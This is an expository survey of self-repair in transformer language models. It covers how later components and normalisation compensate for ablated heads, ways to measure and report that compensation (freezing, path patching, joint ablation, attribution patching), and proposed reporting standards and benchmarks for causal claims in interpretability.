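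Rushing and Nanda measured how often each kind of ablation shrinks the residual stream, using head 11.2 of Pythia-160M and the 2% of tokens on which that head had the highest direct effect. Resampling shrank it on 90.66% of these tokens, mean ablation on 98.75% and zero ablation on all of them. They chose this head because it shows the effect well. For another head in the last layer, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been raising it. For one head in GPT-2 small, however, all three ablations changed the size of the residual stream by similar amounts.

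Across models, the researchers attribute about 30% to normalisation, but this figure is rough and they describe it in two ways. In the experiment, it is a share of the head's direct effect, but in the introduction and discussion they call it a share of the self-repair. If later changes restore 60% of a head's direct effect, 30% of the direct effect is half of the self-repair. They also clipped each token's percentage to between 0 and 100 because some values were extreme. They recommend treating the figure as a sign that the mechanism matters, not as a precise measurement.

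### Removed suppression

Ablating a component can also stop a later component from counteracting it. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit, and a later neuron that reads the head's output subtracts 0.7. Ablating the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3 and self-repair is 0.7, even though no component has taken over the head's function. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure, because the neuron had been erasing part of what the head wrote.

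The best-understood example is head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, one of the two negative name movers. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues studied it on ordinary web text in *Copy Suppression* (2023). When earlier layers predict a token that already occurs in the prompt, the head attends to that token and lowers its logit. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" again, and the head suppresses it, which makes "war" more likely. Removing everything the head does except this behaviour preserved 76.9% of its effect on the output.

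In the IOI task, heads 10.7 and 11.10 suppress the name movers' prediction. When McDougall and colleagues ablated the name movers, most of what these two heads had been suppressing disappeared, so they lowered the correct name's logit less. They accounted for 39% of the self-repair. The researchers calculated this share from changes in the direct effects of later attention heads, so it excludes normalisation and cannot be added to the 30% that Rushing and Nanda report for ordinary text.

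Suppression heads can also compensate for each other. If researchers ablate head 10.7, the repeated token stays more probable, and head 11.10 often suppresses it instead.

Single MLP neurons can compensate for a noticeable share of an ablated head's effect. Rushing and Nanda ablated head 30.8 in Llama-7B and ranked the 11,008 neurons of the final MLP layer by how much they compensated. The top neuron made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. In most of the models they examined this way, the top neurons had been lowering the correct token's logit before the ablation, as anti-erasure predicts. But the neurons that compensate most vary from prompt to prompt. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of the tokens. Many other neurons also changed slightly in both directions, so the contributions of the top few can add up to more than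 the layer's total self-repair.

### Takeover by other heads

McDougall and colleagues analyzed the weights and found that when the name movers predict a name, suppression heads attend to it more and backup name movers attend to it less. Ablating the name movers makes the backup heads attend to the name more and copy it to the output, which raises its logit.

Researchers only partly understand what controls the backup heads. McDougall and colleagues passed the effects of the ablation to these heads, but first removed the direction in the residual stream that raises the logit of the predicted name. Most of the heads still responded in much the same way, so some other part of the name movers' output must carry the signal.

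Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured all three mechanisms together. They set heads that retrieve the right name in the IOI task to zero and divided the result as follows:

harm = deficit − release − backup − normalisation

The deficit is what the ablated heads directly contributed to the logit difference, and the harm is how far the logit difference fell. Release is the reduction in suppression, and backup is the net change in the direct effects of all other heads and MLP layers. When ten heads were ablated in GPT-2 XL, self-repair totalled 0.97 logits, of which backup restored 0.51 and release 0.32. That leaves 0.14, or about 14%, for normalisation. The backup term also includes MLP neurons that stop suppressing the answer, so it does not measure takeover alone.

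### Repair or by-product

McGrath and colleagues were puzzled that a network can compensate for an ablation, since this kind of damage never occurs in normal use and the ability seems to waste parameters. They suggest that training may occasionally break a component, which would favour networks that can work without it, but they stress that this is a conjecture.

Rushing and Nanda also assumed at first that self-repair had a purpose. After the normalisation result, they dropped that assumption for part of the effect, because that part follows arithmetically from dividing by a smaller number. They suggest that other cases may also be side effects, caused by activations unlike any the network normally produces.

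Later components can also compensate when a component is damaged but not completely removed. Gupta and colleagues rounded the weights of ten heads in Pythia-410M to 4 bits, which left the heads active but less accurate. The heads lost 1.70 logits of direct contribution, but the logit difference fell by only 0.54. The rounding was still an unusual disturbance because it was deliberately poor.

There is good evidence that compensation through removed suppression is a by-product of the suppressing head's normal function. Head 10.7 in GPT-2 small is useful even when no name mover is ablated, because it reduces overconfidence. When McDougall and colleagues removed its direct effect, the model went from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident overall.

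A layer can also partly undo what the previous layer added when nothing has been ablated. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what adjacent layers add to the residual stream in seven model families. In five of them, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, a layer tends to reverse part of the previous layer's contribution. The average cosine similarity of the two contributions was about −0.2, where −1 means opposite directions and 0 means unrelated ones.

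Patrawala and colleagues then rescaled the previous layer's output before the next layer read it. The next layer's opposition changed nearly linearly with the scale, strengthening when they doubled the output and weakening when they reduced it. When they removed the output entirely, the next layer could even write in the same direction as the missing output. This result fits the same trend, though on its own it might look like a repair mechanism. But they caution that such extreme settings are unnatural and that the compensation may have a separate cause. They also found no such opposition between adjacent layers in GPT-2, so it does not explain the backup heads there.

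Takeover is harder to dismiss as a side effect of suppression. Rushing and Nanda propose the iterative inference hypothesis, under which self-repair needs no mechanism of its own. In this account, the residual stream holds an estimate of the final answer, and each layer updates it to reduce the remaining error. If several heads can do a task, the first one does it and also produces a signal that it is done. Ablating that head leaves the task undone, so a later head does it instead.

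Three observations support the hypothesis:

- Some heads write less when their own output is already in the stream. Rushing and Nanda added the output of head 21.1 in GPT-2 medium to the stream that the head reads. Its direct effect fell, and it fell further as they added more.
- Backup name movers sometimes move names in ordinary text with nothing ablated, so they are not only spares.
- When the researchers gave the backup heads the stream that the name movers normally read, the backup heads began to move names.

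The last experiment is weaker evidence than it looks, because it effectively zero-ablates every component between the two sets of heads. Some heads also write more, not less, after receiving their own output. The hypothesis does not seem to fit every kind of head. Rushing and Nanda noticed informally that later heads do not seem to compensate when induction heads or heads that attend to the previous token are ablated. The S-inhibition heads are also hard to reconcile with the hypothesis, because they perform a specific step that later heads depend on. Iterative inference may describe the final stages of a computation, where many heads can write an answer, better than it describes the earlier steps.

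Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair does have a single explanation, which is that later components already respond to the ablated one in the intact network. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, carried about half of the effect. They paired each true statement with a false one and gradually changed the core's activation from its normal value (λ = 1), through the midpoint of the pair (λ = 0), to its value on the other statement (λ = −1). At each setting, they measured how much a later unit, such as a neuron, contributed to the right verdict. They found that this contribution roughly follows a straight line:

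E(λ) = own + γλ

For one neuron in Mistral-7B, "own" is about −0.39 and γ is about −0.40. In the intact model, the neuron lowers the score of the right verdict by 0.79. It lowers the score by 0.39 at the midpoint and has almost no effect when the core has the opposite value. If a component switched on only after losing the core's signal, its effect would instead have stayed at the original level and then jumped.

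Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later units and found that 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, 52 of them negative. Lines fitted at three settings explained 65% to 91% of the variance at intermediate settings, depending on the model. When the researchers changed name movers 9.6 and 9.9 in GPT-2 small on IOI prompts, seven of the ten later heads in the circuit followed their fitted lines, all with negative slopes. Head 10.7 had by far the steepest slope, at −0.89.

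On this account, ordinary ablations change the signal by different amounts, which the experimenter hasn't chosen. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, so the midpoint is 2. On the true statement, setting the neuron to zero corresponds to λ = −2, which is twice as far below the midpoint as the false statement's activation. On the false statement, the same ablation corresponds to λ = 2 and strengthens the signal for "false". Later components may therefore respond to the ablation in opposite ways on the two statements.

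These results are good evidence against a simple switch, but they do not rule out takeover. Ahmad and colleagues call every unit with a negative slope a counterweight, even if it does not oppose the right verdict in the intact model. Another Mistral neuron in their results has an "own" value of 0.095 and a γ of −0.093. According to the fitted line, it contributes almost nothing in the intact model (0.002) and 0.19 when the core has the opposite value, as a backup would if it took over gradually.

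Ahmad and colleagues found that a slight curve predicts the intermediate settings better than a straight line, and that most responses level off once λ falls below −1, which can easily happen in a zero ablation. They attribute at most 4.5% of the responses they checked to normalisation, but they checked only swaps between paired statements. They accept that deleting a component is more likely than a swap to shrink the residual stream, so their figure doesn't contradict the 30% from Rushing and Nanda.

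### Larger and newer models

Gupta and colleagues repeated their IOI analysis in six Pythia models trained on the same data. They ablated enough of each model's retrieval to create a deficit of roughly 0.8 logits. In a second run, they also held the main backup heads at their normal outputs, so that these heads could not respond:

| Model size | Deficit | Harm | Share of deficit repaired | Harm with backup heads held |
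|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 108% | 0.08 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 128% | −0.13 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 104% | 0.35 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 46% | 1.32 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 32% | 0.68 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 32% | 0.88 |

The three smallest models overcompensated, so their logit difference in favor of the right name was slightly larger after the ablation than before it. The three largest models repaired less than half of the deficit, partly because they had less suppression to remove. Suppression heads lowered the logit difference by about 1.1 in the 410M model but by only 0.2 in the 12B model.

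Gupta and colleagues suggest that small models overshoot and that later layers correct this. In the four smallest models, the preference for the right name peaked before the last layer and then fell, while in the two largest it was highest at the end. If so, suppression in the small models mainly corrects the overshoot, and self-repair is again a by-product. In the four models followed through training, overshoot and suppression broadly developed together, which fits this explanation but does not prove it.

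The largest model still had backup heads. Holding them at their normal outputs increased the harm by 0.30, although the direct effects of the responding heads had risen by only 0.07 in total. Gupta and colleagues needed 34 heads to cover 90% of the positive response in the 12B model, but only one in the 1B model. Changes in opposite directions may partly cancel across so many heads, but they have not yet tested this.

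Self-repair may not generally fade with size. Gupta and colleagues found a similar trend in OPT, another model family, and when they rounded the heads' weights instead of ablating the heads. But repair did not fall steadily with size when they removed a random half of the attention heads. All their prompts came from the IOI task, and their confidence intervals do not cover differences between training runs. McGrath and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model restored about 70% of the lost logit in its middle layers. That is more than twice the share in the Pythia model of nearly the same size, but they used factual prompts, ablated whole layers by resampling, and measured repair with a different metric. Any of these differences could explain the gap.

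Evidence on current models is thin. The largest model that Gupta and colleagues ablated has 12 billion parameters and dates from 2023, and the four that Ahmad and colleagues used for their true-or-false task date from 2024. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) studied newer and larger models, including Qwen3-32B and Gemma 4 31B, but they damaged the prompts, for example by deleting or misspelling words, not the network. They describe recovery from such errors as related to self-repair but distinct from it.

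## Checking for compensation and reporting it

Researchers have to measure self-repair in each experiment, because it varies too much between heads, prompts and models for any standard correction to turn an ablation effect into a direct effect. The basic check takes little extra work, because it compares every component's direct effect between the two runs that an ablation already needs.

### The basic check

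1. Run the network unchanged on each prompt. Record the score, the size σ of the final residual stream and the direct effect of every component.
2. Ablate the target and record the score and all the direct effects again, still dividing by the σ from the first run.
3. Subtract each value in the first run from its value in the second.
4. Subtract the change in the target's direct effect from the change in the score. The result is the self-repair.
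5. Add up the changes in the later heads and, separately, in the later MLP layers. The rest of the self-repair comes from the final normalisation.
6. List the later components that changed most in either direction, with their direct effects before and after.

Rushing and Nanda write the split in step 5 as

self-repair = Σ ΔDE(later heads) + Σ ΔDE(later MLP layers) + normalisation

They obtain the last term by subtraction, so it also includes any error in the other two. Checking the components before the target can help catch errors. The ablation cannot affect these components, so any change in their direct effects points to a bug.

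If the score is a single logit, researchers should first subtract the average logit over the vocabulary, because raising every logit equally leaves the probabilities unchanged. Resample ablation also needs several draws. McGrath and colleagues averaged over 15 because the result varied substantially from one replacement to another. McDougall and colleagues plot each later head's direct effect after the ablation against its direct effect before it, so heads that compensated lie above the diagonal.

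### A worked split

Take the earlier head with a direct effect of 0.50, whose ablation lowers the right answer's logit by only 0.20, so that self-repair is 0.30. If the logit starts at 5.00, the direct effects might be:

| Component | Clean run | After ablation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablated head | 0.50 | 0.00 | −0.50 |
| Later head A | −0.15 | −0.05 | +0.10 |
| Later head B | 0.05 | 0.12 | +0.07 |
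| Other later heads | 0.40 | 0.35 | −0.05 |
| Later MLP layers | −0.30 | −0.22 | +0.08 |
| Everything earlier | 4.50 | 4.50 | 0 |
| Normalisation | – | – | +0.10 |
| Logit | 5.00 | 4.80 | −0.20 |

The later heads restored 0.12 in total, the later MLP layers 0.08 and normalisation 0.10. After the ablation, the direct effects add up to 4.70, and normalisation raises this to 4.80 because the residual stream shrank by about 2%.

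Without the check, a paper would probably report that the head contributes 0.20 to the logit. With it, the paper can report that the head writes 0.50 and that 60% of this is recovered after the ablation. Only head B clearly writes more of the answer than before, and its extra 0.07 is 14% of what the ablated head wrote. Another 0.10 of the recovery comes from normalisation rather than from any component. Head A and the MLP layers contribute to the recovery only because they lower the logit less than before, so they have not taken over any of the ablated head's work. It would therefore be wrong to report that other components back up 60% of that work.

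The check is especially useful for comparing ablation effects across models or stages of training. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) followed head 9.9 while fine-tuning a model on the IOI task and found that the head's self-repair grew roughly linearly with time until an abrupt shift. While self-repair is growing, the head's ablation effect could shrink even if the head writes as much as before.

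### Freezing later components

A list of changed direct effects does not show what would have happened if those components had not responded. To find out, researchers can freeze a component, which means holding it at its clean output while the target stays ablated. In the worked example, freezing different things would give:

| Held at its clean value | Fall in the logit | What the result isolates |
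|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.20 | The total effect |
| Final normalisation factor | 0.30 | The effect without help from normalisation |
| All later heads and MLP layers | 0.40 | The effect with help from normalisation only |
| All of these | 0.50 | The direct effect |

The 0.40 assumes that the stream still shrinks by about 2%. Rushing and Nanda compared the last two conditions on real heads, as part of their evidence that normalisation contributes to self-repair. Researchers should also report which normalisation factors they froze. Many transformers normalise the stream before each layer as well as at the end. Freezing the final factor doesn't change how the later components respond, but freezing the earlier factors changes those components' inputs.

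When researchers freeze only some of the later components, the others can respond differently. Gupta and colleagues provide a striking case in their Pythia models. These are their results for three of the models, in logits:

| | 410M | 1B | 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct contribution lost | 0.797 | 0.795 | 0.851 |
| Restored by suppression heads | 0.583 | −0.045 | 0.076 |
| Restored by other heads | 0.171 | 1.106 | 0.071 |
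| Restored by MLP layers | −0.010 | −0.085 | 0.073 |
| Restored by normalisation | 0.120 | 0.045 | 0.049 |
| Fall in the logit difference | −0.067 | −0.226 | 0.581 |
| Fall with backup heads frozen | 0.078 | −0.125 | 0.878 |
| Fall with backup and suppression heads frozen | 0.728 | 0.815 | 1.018 |

In the 1B model, other heads restored 1.106 logits and the suppression heads restored nothing. One backup head supplied at least 90% of the positive response on the prompts used to select it, yet freezing it increased the harm by only 0.101. Freezing the suppression heads as well increased the harm by another 0.940. The backup head had probably put the right name back into the residual stream, so the suppression heads had as much to suppress as before. When the backup head was frozen, they compensated by suppressing less. A component that barely changes in the basic check can therefore still compensate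 when another component is frozen.

Gupta and colleagues also ran two controls. In one, they froze heads that had shown little response, to see how much harm freezing does by itself. In the other, they tested the code by replacing clean values with identical ones, which should change nothing.

### Patching single paths

Freezing shows how much a response matters, but not whether the later component was reacting to the target directly or to something in between. Path patching can separate these routes. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended it to any set of paths through a network. Take two layers, f₀ and f₁, that each add their output to the stream. The network computes f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x, in which the input occurs four times, once for each path to the output. Giving each occurrence its own copy yields

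Y = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

Changing x₁ alone alters only the direct path from f₀ to the output, and changing x₃ alone alters only the path from f₀ through f₁. Suppose f₀ doubles its input, f₁ multiplies its input by −½, and x is 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted one:

| Corrupted copies | Output | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 0 |
| x₁ (direct path) | −0.5 | −2 |
| x₃ (path through f₁) | 2.5 | +1 |
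| x₁ and x₃ (all of f₀) | 0.5 | −1 |

Corrupting all of f₀ shows only the net change of −1. Corrupting each path separately shows that f₀ contributes 2 directly and that f₁ normally removes 1 of that. If f₁ multiplied its input by −1 instead, the two changes would cancel and f₀ would seem irrelevant. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues acknowledge that a set of cancelling paths is unimportant under their test, so researchers looking for compensation have to patch such paths one at a time.

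In an experiment on real heads, Gupta and colleagues removed the retrieval heads' output only from the input of selected later heads. The backup heads had compensated when the retrieval heads were fully ablated, but here they hardly responded or even wrote slightly less. They seem to react to a wider change in the computation, not just to the missing input. The suppression heads did respond to the removal, which fits the idea that they read the retrieved name directly.

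McDougall and colleagues ablated paths from suppression head 10.7 in GPT-2 small. Ablating all of its indirect paths raised the model's loss about twice as much as ablating all except the one to head 11.10, a second suppression head. Up to half of the indirect effect on the loss therefore involves head 11.10. The KL divergence was nearly the same in both experiments, so the choice of metric matters here too.

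### Ablating the compensators as well

Joint ablation removes the target T together with a suspected compensator C. If C affects the output only directly and nothing else responds to its removal, then

effect(T and C) − effect(T) − effect(C) = change in C's direct effect when T is missing

In the worked example, ablating head B alone lowers the logit by 0.05, and ablating it with the target lowers the logit by 0.32, if we ignore any further change in normalisation. The separate effects add up to 0.25, so ablating both lowers the logit by an extra 0.07, which is the amount head B restored when only the target was ablated.

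But extra damage does not prove that C is a backup. Ablating head A alone raises the logit by 0.15, so its effect is −0.15. Ablating it together with the target lowers the logit by 0.15, which is 0.10 more than the sum of the separate effects. So head A passes the test with a higher score than head B, even though it is a suppressor. Telling the two heads apart requires measuring their direct effects in the clean run.

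Researchers can also apply joint ablation to the target itself if several components carry the same signal. In two-neuron cores, Ahmad and colleagues found that disturbing both neurons moved the later units more than disturbing either alone. For small disturbances, the joint response exceeded the sum of the two separate responses. They attribute the excess to the signal that the untouched neuron still carries when researchers disturb only one. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) warns more generally that an account of a circuit can agree with the results of every single-component patch and still be wrong about the effect of changing two heads at once.

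### Is an ablation effect a lower bound?

Since self-repair hides part of what a component does, it is tempting to conclude that the component contributes at least as much as its ablation effect. If the replacement has no direct effect,

fall in the score = direct effect − self-repair

so for a direct contribution the claim holds only if self-repair is not negative. Breakage makes it negative. Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5, and a later head that relies on it loses 0.4 of its own contribution. The score then falls by 0.9. McGrath and colleagues originally expected ablation effects to be at least as large as direct effects for this reason, which is the opposite of the lower-bound claim.

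It is reasonable to count the 0.4 as part of the first head's contribution if the later head failed because it lacked information, but not if it failed because the replacement was misleading or off-distribution. Compensation by some later components can also mask further damage from others. When Gupta and colleagues froze both groups of heads in the 12B model, the logit difference fell by 1.018, more than the 0.851 that the ablated heads had contributed. The other later components and normalisation must therefore have made the damage worse on balance.

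The claim also fails when self-repair overcorrects. If a head's direct effect is 0.5 and self-repair is 1.2, the score rises by 0.7. The measured effect of −0.7 is technically below 0.5, but it wrongly suggests that the head was harmful. If a study ranks components by the absolute size of their effects, the head gets 0.7, which is more than it contributed. For a head that really is harmful, the bound fails even with partial compensation, because compensation moves the negative effect closer to zero and so above the direct effect.

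An ablation effect is therefore a lower bound only if the component is helpful and neither breakage nor overcorrection outweighs the rest. To check this, researchers have to measure the direct effect, which makes the bound unnecessary.

### Searching for components whose effects cancel

Compensation also causes problems earlier, when researchers choose which components to study. Patching every component can take far too much compute. A 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model has about 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position on a 1,024-token prompt. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once by multiplying the change in each activation by the gradient, the rate at which the metric changes with that activation.

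Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found that this estimate can miss components whose direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose the direct effect is 1 and the indirect effect is −0.9, so the total is 0.1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, giving −0.99, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

The remedy, GradDrop, repeats the estimate once for each layer while blocking the gradient through that layer, then adds up the absolute values and divides by the number of layers minus one. In a hypothetical twelve-layer network where the whole indirect effect runs through one layer, blocking that layer gives an estimate of 1, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten gives 0.01. The result is (1 + 0 + 10 × 0.01)/11 = 0.1. This matches the true total only because of the numbers chosen, but the component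 no longer disappears from the ranking.

In Pythia-12B, the three most prominent neurons that GradDrop recovered had direct effects equal to 5.35, 12.2 and 0 times their total effects. The median ratio among neurons with any direct effect was 0.77. Cancellation with a direct effect explains the first two neurons well, but not the third, which had no direct effect. GradDrop helped less when results were averaged over many prompt pairs, because the cancellation tended to vary from pair to pair.

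GradDrop still estimates total effects, so even a perfect estimate would be zero for a head that later components fully compensate for. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that direct effects are easy to compute for every component. A search that ranks components by both measures would find a compensated head by its direct effect and an S-inhibition head by its total effect. Kramár and colleagues also patch random subsets of the remaining components to estimate the largest effect they could have missed, but this test assumes that effects roughly add up, which may not hold when components compensate for one another.

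*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) adds a correction for curvature (changes in the gradient) and applies it only to components that a diagnostic flags as unreliable. The diagnostic flagged 7.0% of components in Pythia-410M, 14.9% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 19.0% in Gemma-2-2B, and the correction reduced the median error by 10.1%, 23.9% and 30.1% respectively. The corrected estimates are closer to the results of real patching, but real patching is still subject to self-repair.

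### Limits of the check

Direct effects measure what components contribute to the logits, so they do not show how the network rebuilds the information behind those contributions. McGrath and colleagues note that later layers may replace the features an ablated layer would have supplied, as well as its effect on the output. A head that rebuilds such a feature for other components may have no direct effect, so the basic check attributes its compensation to the components that use its output. Ahmad and colleagues therefore patch a later unit in both the intact and the disturbed network and compare its total effects. They argue that earlier studies found compensators only in late layers because those studies relied on direct effects. Their method requires additional runs for every unit and still misses features that do not affect the chosen metric.

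Average self-repair may not match the self-repair on any individual prompt. In the worked example, an average of 0.3 could come from 0.8 on half of the prompts and −0.2 on the other half. If the direct effect is 0.5 on every prompt, the ablation would raise the logit by 0.3 on the first half, which is overcorrection, and lower it by 0.7 on the second, which is breakage. The average alone would look like moderate repair.

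Like other normalised scores, self-repair as a percentage of the direct effect becomes extreme when the denominator is small. Rushing and Nanda clipped their percentages for this reason, but they warn that, as a result, their 30% figure for normalisation could partly reflect normalisation restoring more than the whole direct effect in about 30% of cases. Gupta and colleagues instead use a ratio of averages, which is more stable but hides the spread.

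The follow-up tests also put the network into states that it never reaches by itself. A frozen head writes what it would write if the target were intact, but the stream it writes into lacks the target's output. Joint ablation replaces more of the network. Rushing and Nanda suggest freezing the normalisation factor or patching single paths to limit the disturbance, but these methods also combine values from different runs. Freezing can also change the damage under study. In the 1.4B Pythia model, Gupta and colleagues had weakened one target head instead of removing it, and its output changed when they froze the backup heads. The loss of direct contribution fell from 0.756 to 0.707, so part of the difference in harm came from a different amount of damage.

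### What to report about compensation

- The components: the target, the later components that the researchers checked, and whether they treated them as neurons, heads or layers. The list should include components that lower the score. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a circuit with half of the helpful components and none of the harmful ones can appear to recover the full score.
- The method: the replacement value, the metric, what the researchers froze or ablated jointly, and the controls.
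- The prompts: those used to choose the suspected compensators and those used to test them. Gupta and colleagues chose theirs on 1,000 prompts and tested them on 2,000 new ones.
- The size: the direct effect, the total effect and the self-repair in the original units, split into later heads, later MLP layers and normalisation.
- The spread: the distribution of self-repair over prompts, including how often the ablation raised the score and how often it lowered the score by more than the direct effect.
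- The gaps: for example, that the researchers did not test for rebuilt features, for compensation at earlier token positions or for backups that respond only when another compensator is missing.

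## Proposed standards and a worked report

Several groups have proposed different standards for causal claims in interpretability. One requires authors to state their assumptions, another sets the same prompts and metric for everyone, and a third requires a particular kind of control.

### Disclosing assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, borrow a convention from econometrics. Economists who claim that one thing caused another are expected to say which assumptions allow them to infer this from their data. An effect is "identified" if the data and the assumptions together determine it. Lin and Liu have five requirements for papers that make causal claims about a network:

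1. Say in the abstract whether the claim is causal or only an association.
2. If it is causal, name the identification strategy, meaning the method that is supposed to support it.
3. Number the assumptions in a section of the main text, and say what each one asserts, why it is plausible and what evidence there is for it.
4. For each core assumption, give a test that could refute it, an analysis of what changes if it is false, or a finding that would count against it.
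5. Discuss how the conclusions change if key assumptions fail.

They list three assumptions for activation patching. Circuit completeness means that the chosen components account for all the causal pathways behind the behaviour. Pathway exclusivity means that patching does not activate parallel circuits that are normally dormant. Metric sufficiency means that the metric captures the property the researchers care about.

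All three are doubtful for the IOI circuit. It recovers 87% of the logit difference, so something outside it matters. When researchers ablate the name movers, the backup name movers become active, which pathway exclusivity rules out. The logit difference also doesn't capture what makes the network output a name at all.

The analogy with econometrics is limited because economists need assumptions even to estimate the size of an effect, whereas interpretability researchers can measure it directly by rerunning the same prompt with a patch. They need Lin and Liu's assumptions to get from "this patch lowers the logit difference by 0.3" to "this head is how the network chooses the name". Lin and Liu argue that papers often skip this step by presenting a validation metric, such as faithfulness or the size of an ablation effect, as if it alone supported the causal claim.

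### What the audits found

Lin and Liu audited ten papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders (networks trained to split activations into interpretable features), causal abstraction and probing to show that the problem is common. None had a section on identification assumptions, six discussed them in part, and four stated none. Five papers treated a validation metric as causal support, three did so with caveats, and two distinguished the metric from the assumptions. Those two, one by Makelov and colleagues and the other by Canby and colleagues, were mainly about how interpretability methods fail.

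In a larger audit, two coders reviewed 30 papers and again found no section on identification assumptions. Between 19 and 26 of the papers offered a validation metric in place of the assumptions, depending on which rule Lin and Liu used to resolve the coders' disagreements. The problem was rarest among papers on activation patching, at two of seven under the stricter rule, but seven papers are too small a sample to generalize much about the method.

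The figure of zero out of 30 is weak evidence that papers lack a section on assumptions, because the coders saw only each paper's title, abstract, venue, year and type of method. They would probably have found no such section even if every paper had one. Only the ten-paper audit included searches of the main text, and it had a single coder. Lin and Liu also chose the ten papers deliberately rather than at random, so the proportions are not estimates for the field, as they acknowledge.

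The coders also often disagreed. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.26 for whether a paper disclosed its assumptions and 0.43 for whether it substituted a validation metric. When another coder later checked the stricter set of labels, kappa was only 0.08 and 0.25, respectively. Lin and Liu take the disagreement over disclosure as further evidence that papers state their assumptions unclearly. But the coders were unsure whether an informal remark about limitations counted as partial disclosure, and that uncertainty may come from the rubric rather than the papers.

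At least one label also seems too harsh. The audit lists the original IOI study as having no test that could refute its assumptions. But Wang and colleagues tested the circuit's completeness by removing the same heads from the circuit and the full network and comparing the two, and the circuit did badly. Lin and Liu also describe the study as patching ten heads, although the circuit has 26.

The audits therefore show little more than that a few well-known papers lack a dedicated section. The case for disclosure doesn't depend on the audits, because readers cannot judge a claim about a mechanism without knowing its assumptions, however many papers omit them.

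### Objections to formal standards

The first of three objections Lin and Liu answer is that interpretability is engineering, not causal science. They reply that the protocol applies only to papers that use causal vocabulary, and that other authors can describe their results without it. This makes the standard easy to avoid, because "Head 9.9 writes the name" is a causal claim without causal vocabulary. It would be better to apply the requirement to any causal claim, whatever its wording.

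Others may think it too early for formal disclosure. Lin and Liu respond that they only want authors to state what their own interventions already require, and that they do not impose a causal framework. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, accept that researchers have not yet agreed on good practice but think the field has enough experience to start. They cite two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. A third study showed that both were partly right and that their methods had made the results impossible to compare.

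Lan and colleagues propose minimal guidelines, open to revision on a public platform where researchers could also post replications and negative results. One of their precedents is MIAME, a list of the minimum information that biologists need to interpret and reproduce a microarray experiment. Such a list requires only enough detail for others to see which experiment took place, so researchers can use it without agreeing on which experiment is best.

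The most serious worry is that authors will fill in the required section with boilerplate. Lin and Liu want reviewers to distinguish substantive assumptions from perfunctory ones, and they supply templates for each method. But templates make it easier to paste the same three assumptions into every paper. Their fourth requirement, to state a result that would count against an assumption, is a better safeguard because that result has to be specific to the experiment. Lan and colleagues add that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour, so they would treat compliance as one consideration among many.

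### Fixing the choices in a benchmark

Disclosure leaves researchers free to choose their own methods, so two fully documented studies may still be impossible to compare. Mueller and colleagues instead fix the main choices in their benchmark, MIB. To evaluate circuits, they use four tasks (IOI, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours and school science questions) and four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. Each prompt has a fixed counterfactual input, and the metric is the logit difference. A private test set for IOI contains names and objects that do not appear in the public data.

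They define the faithfulness of a circuit C as

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is the logit difference, N is the full network and ∅ is the network with every component ablated. Most discovery methods rank components and leave the researcher to decide how many to keep. To prevent this decision from affecting the comparison, Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the network's edges, and combine the results in two ways:

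CPR = ∫₀¹ f(Cₖ) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk

Here k is the share of edges in the circuit. CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is higher when a method finds components that help with the task. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is 0 if the circuit matches the full network at every size. Suppose one method's circuits have a faithfulness of 1.2 at nearly every size and another's have 0.8. Their CPRs are about 1.2 and 0.8, but both have a CMD of about 0.2. The first method is better at finding helpful components, but the two are equally far from reproducing what the network does.

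Both integrals give most of the weight to large circuits. Sizes from 20% to 100% of the edges make up 80% of the range, while sizes below 1% make up only 1% of it, so a method gains little from finding excellent small circuits. If circuits recovered nothing at any tested size short of the full network, the sum that approximates the CMD integral would be about 0.75, not 1. Random circuits score 0.75 on IOI in GPT-2 small.

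Patching every edge separately gave a CMD of 0.02 on IOI in GPT-2 small, but 0.49 in Qwen-2.5 0.5B, where random circuits scored 0.72. The evaluation was fixed, so a change of metric or replacement value cannot explain this gap. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few prompts for this slow method, or that the separate effects of edges do not predict what happens when many edges are ablated together.

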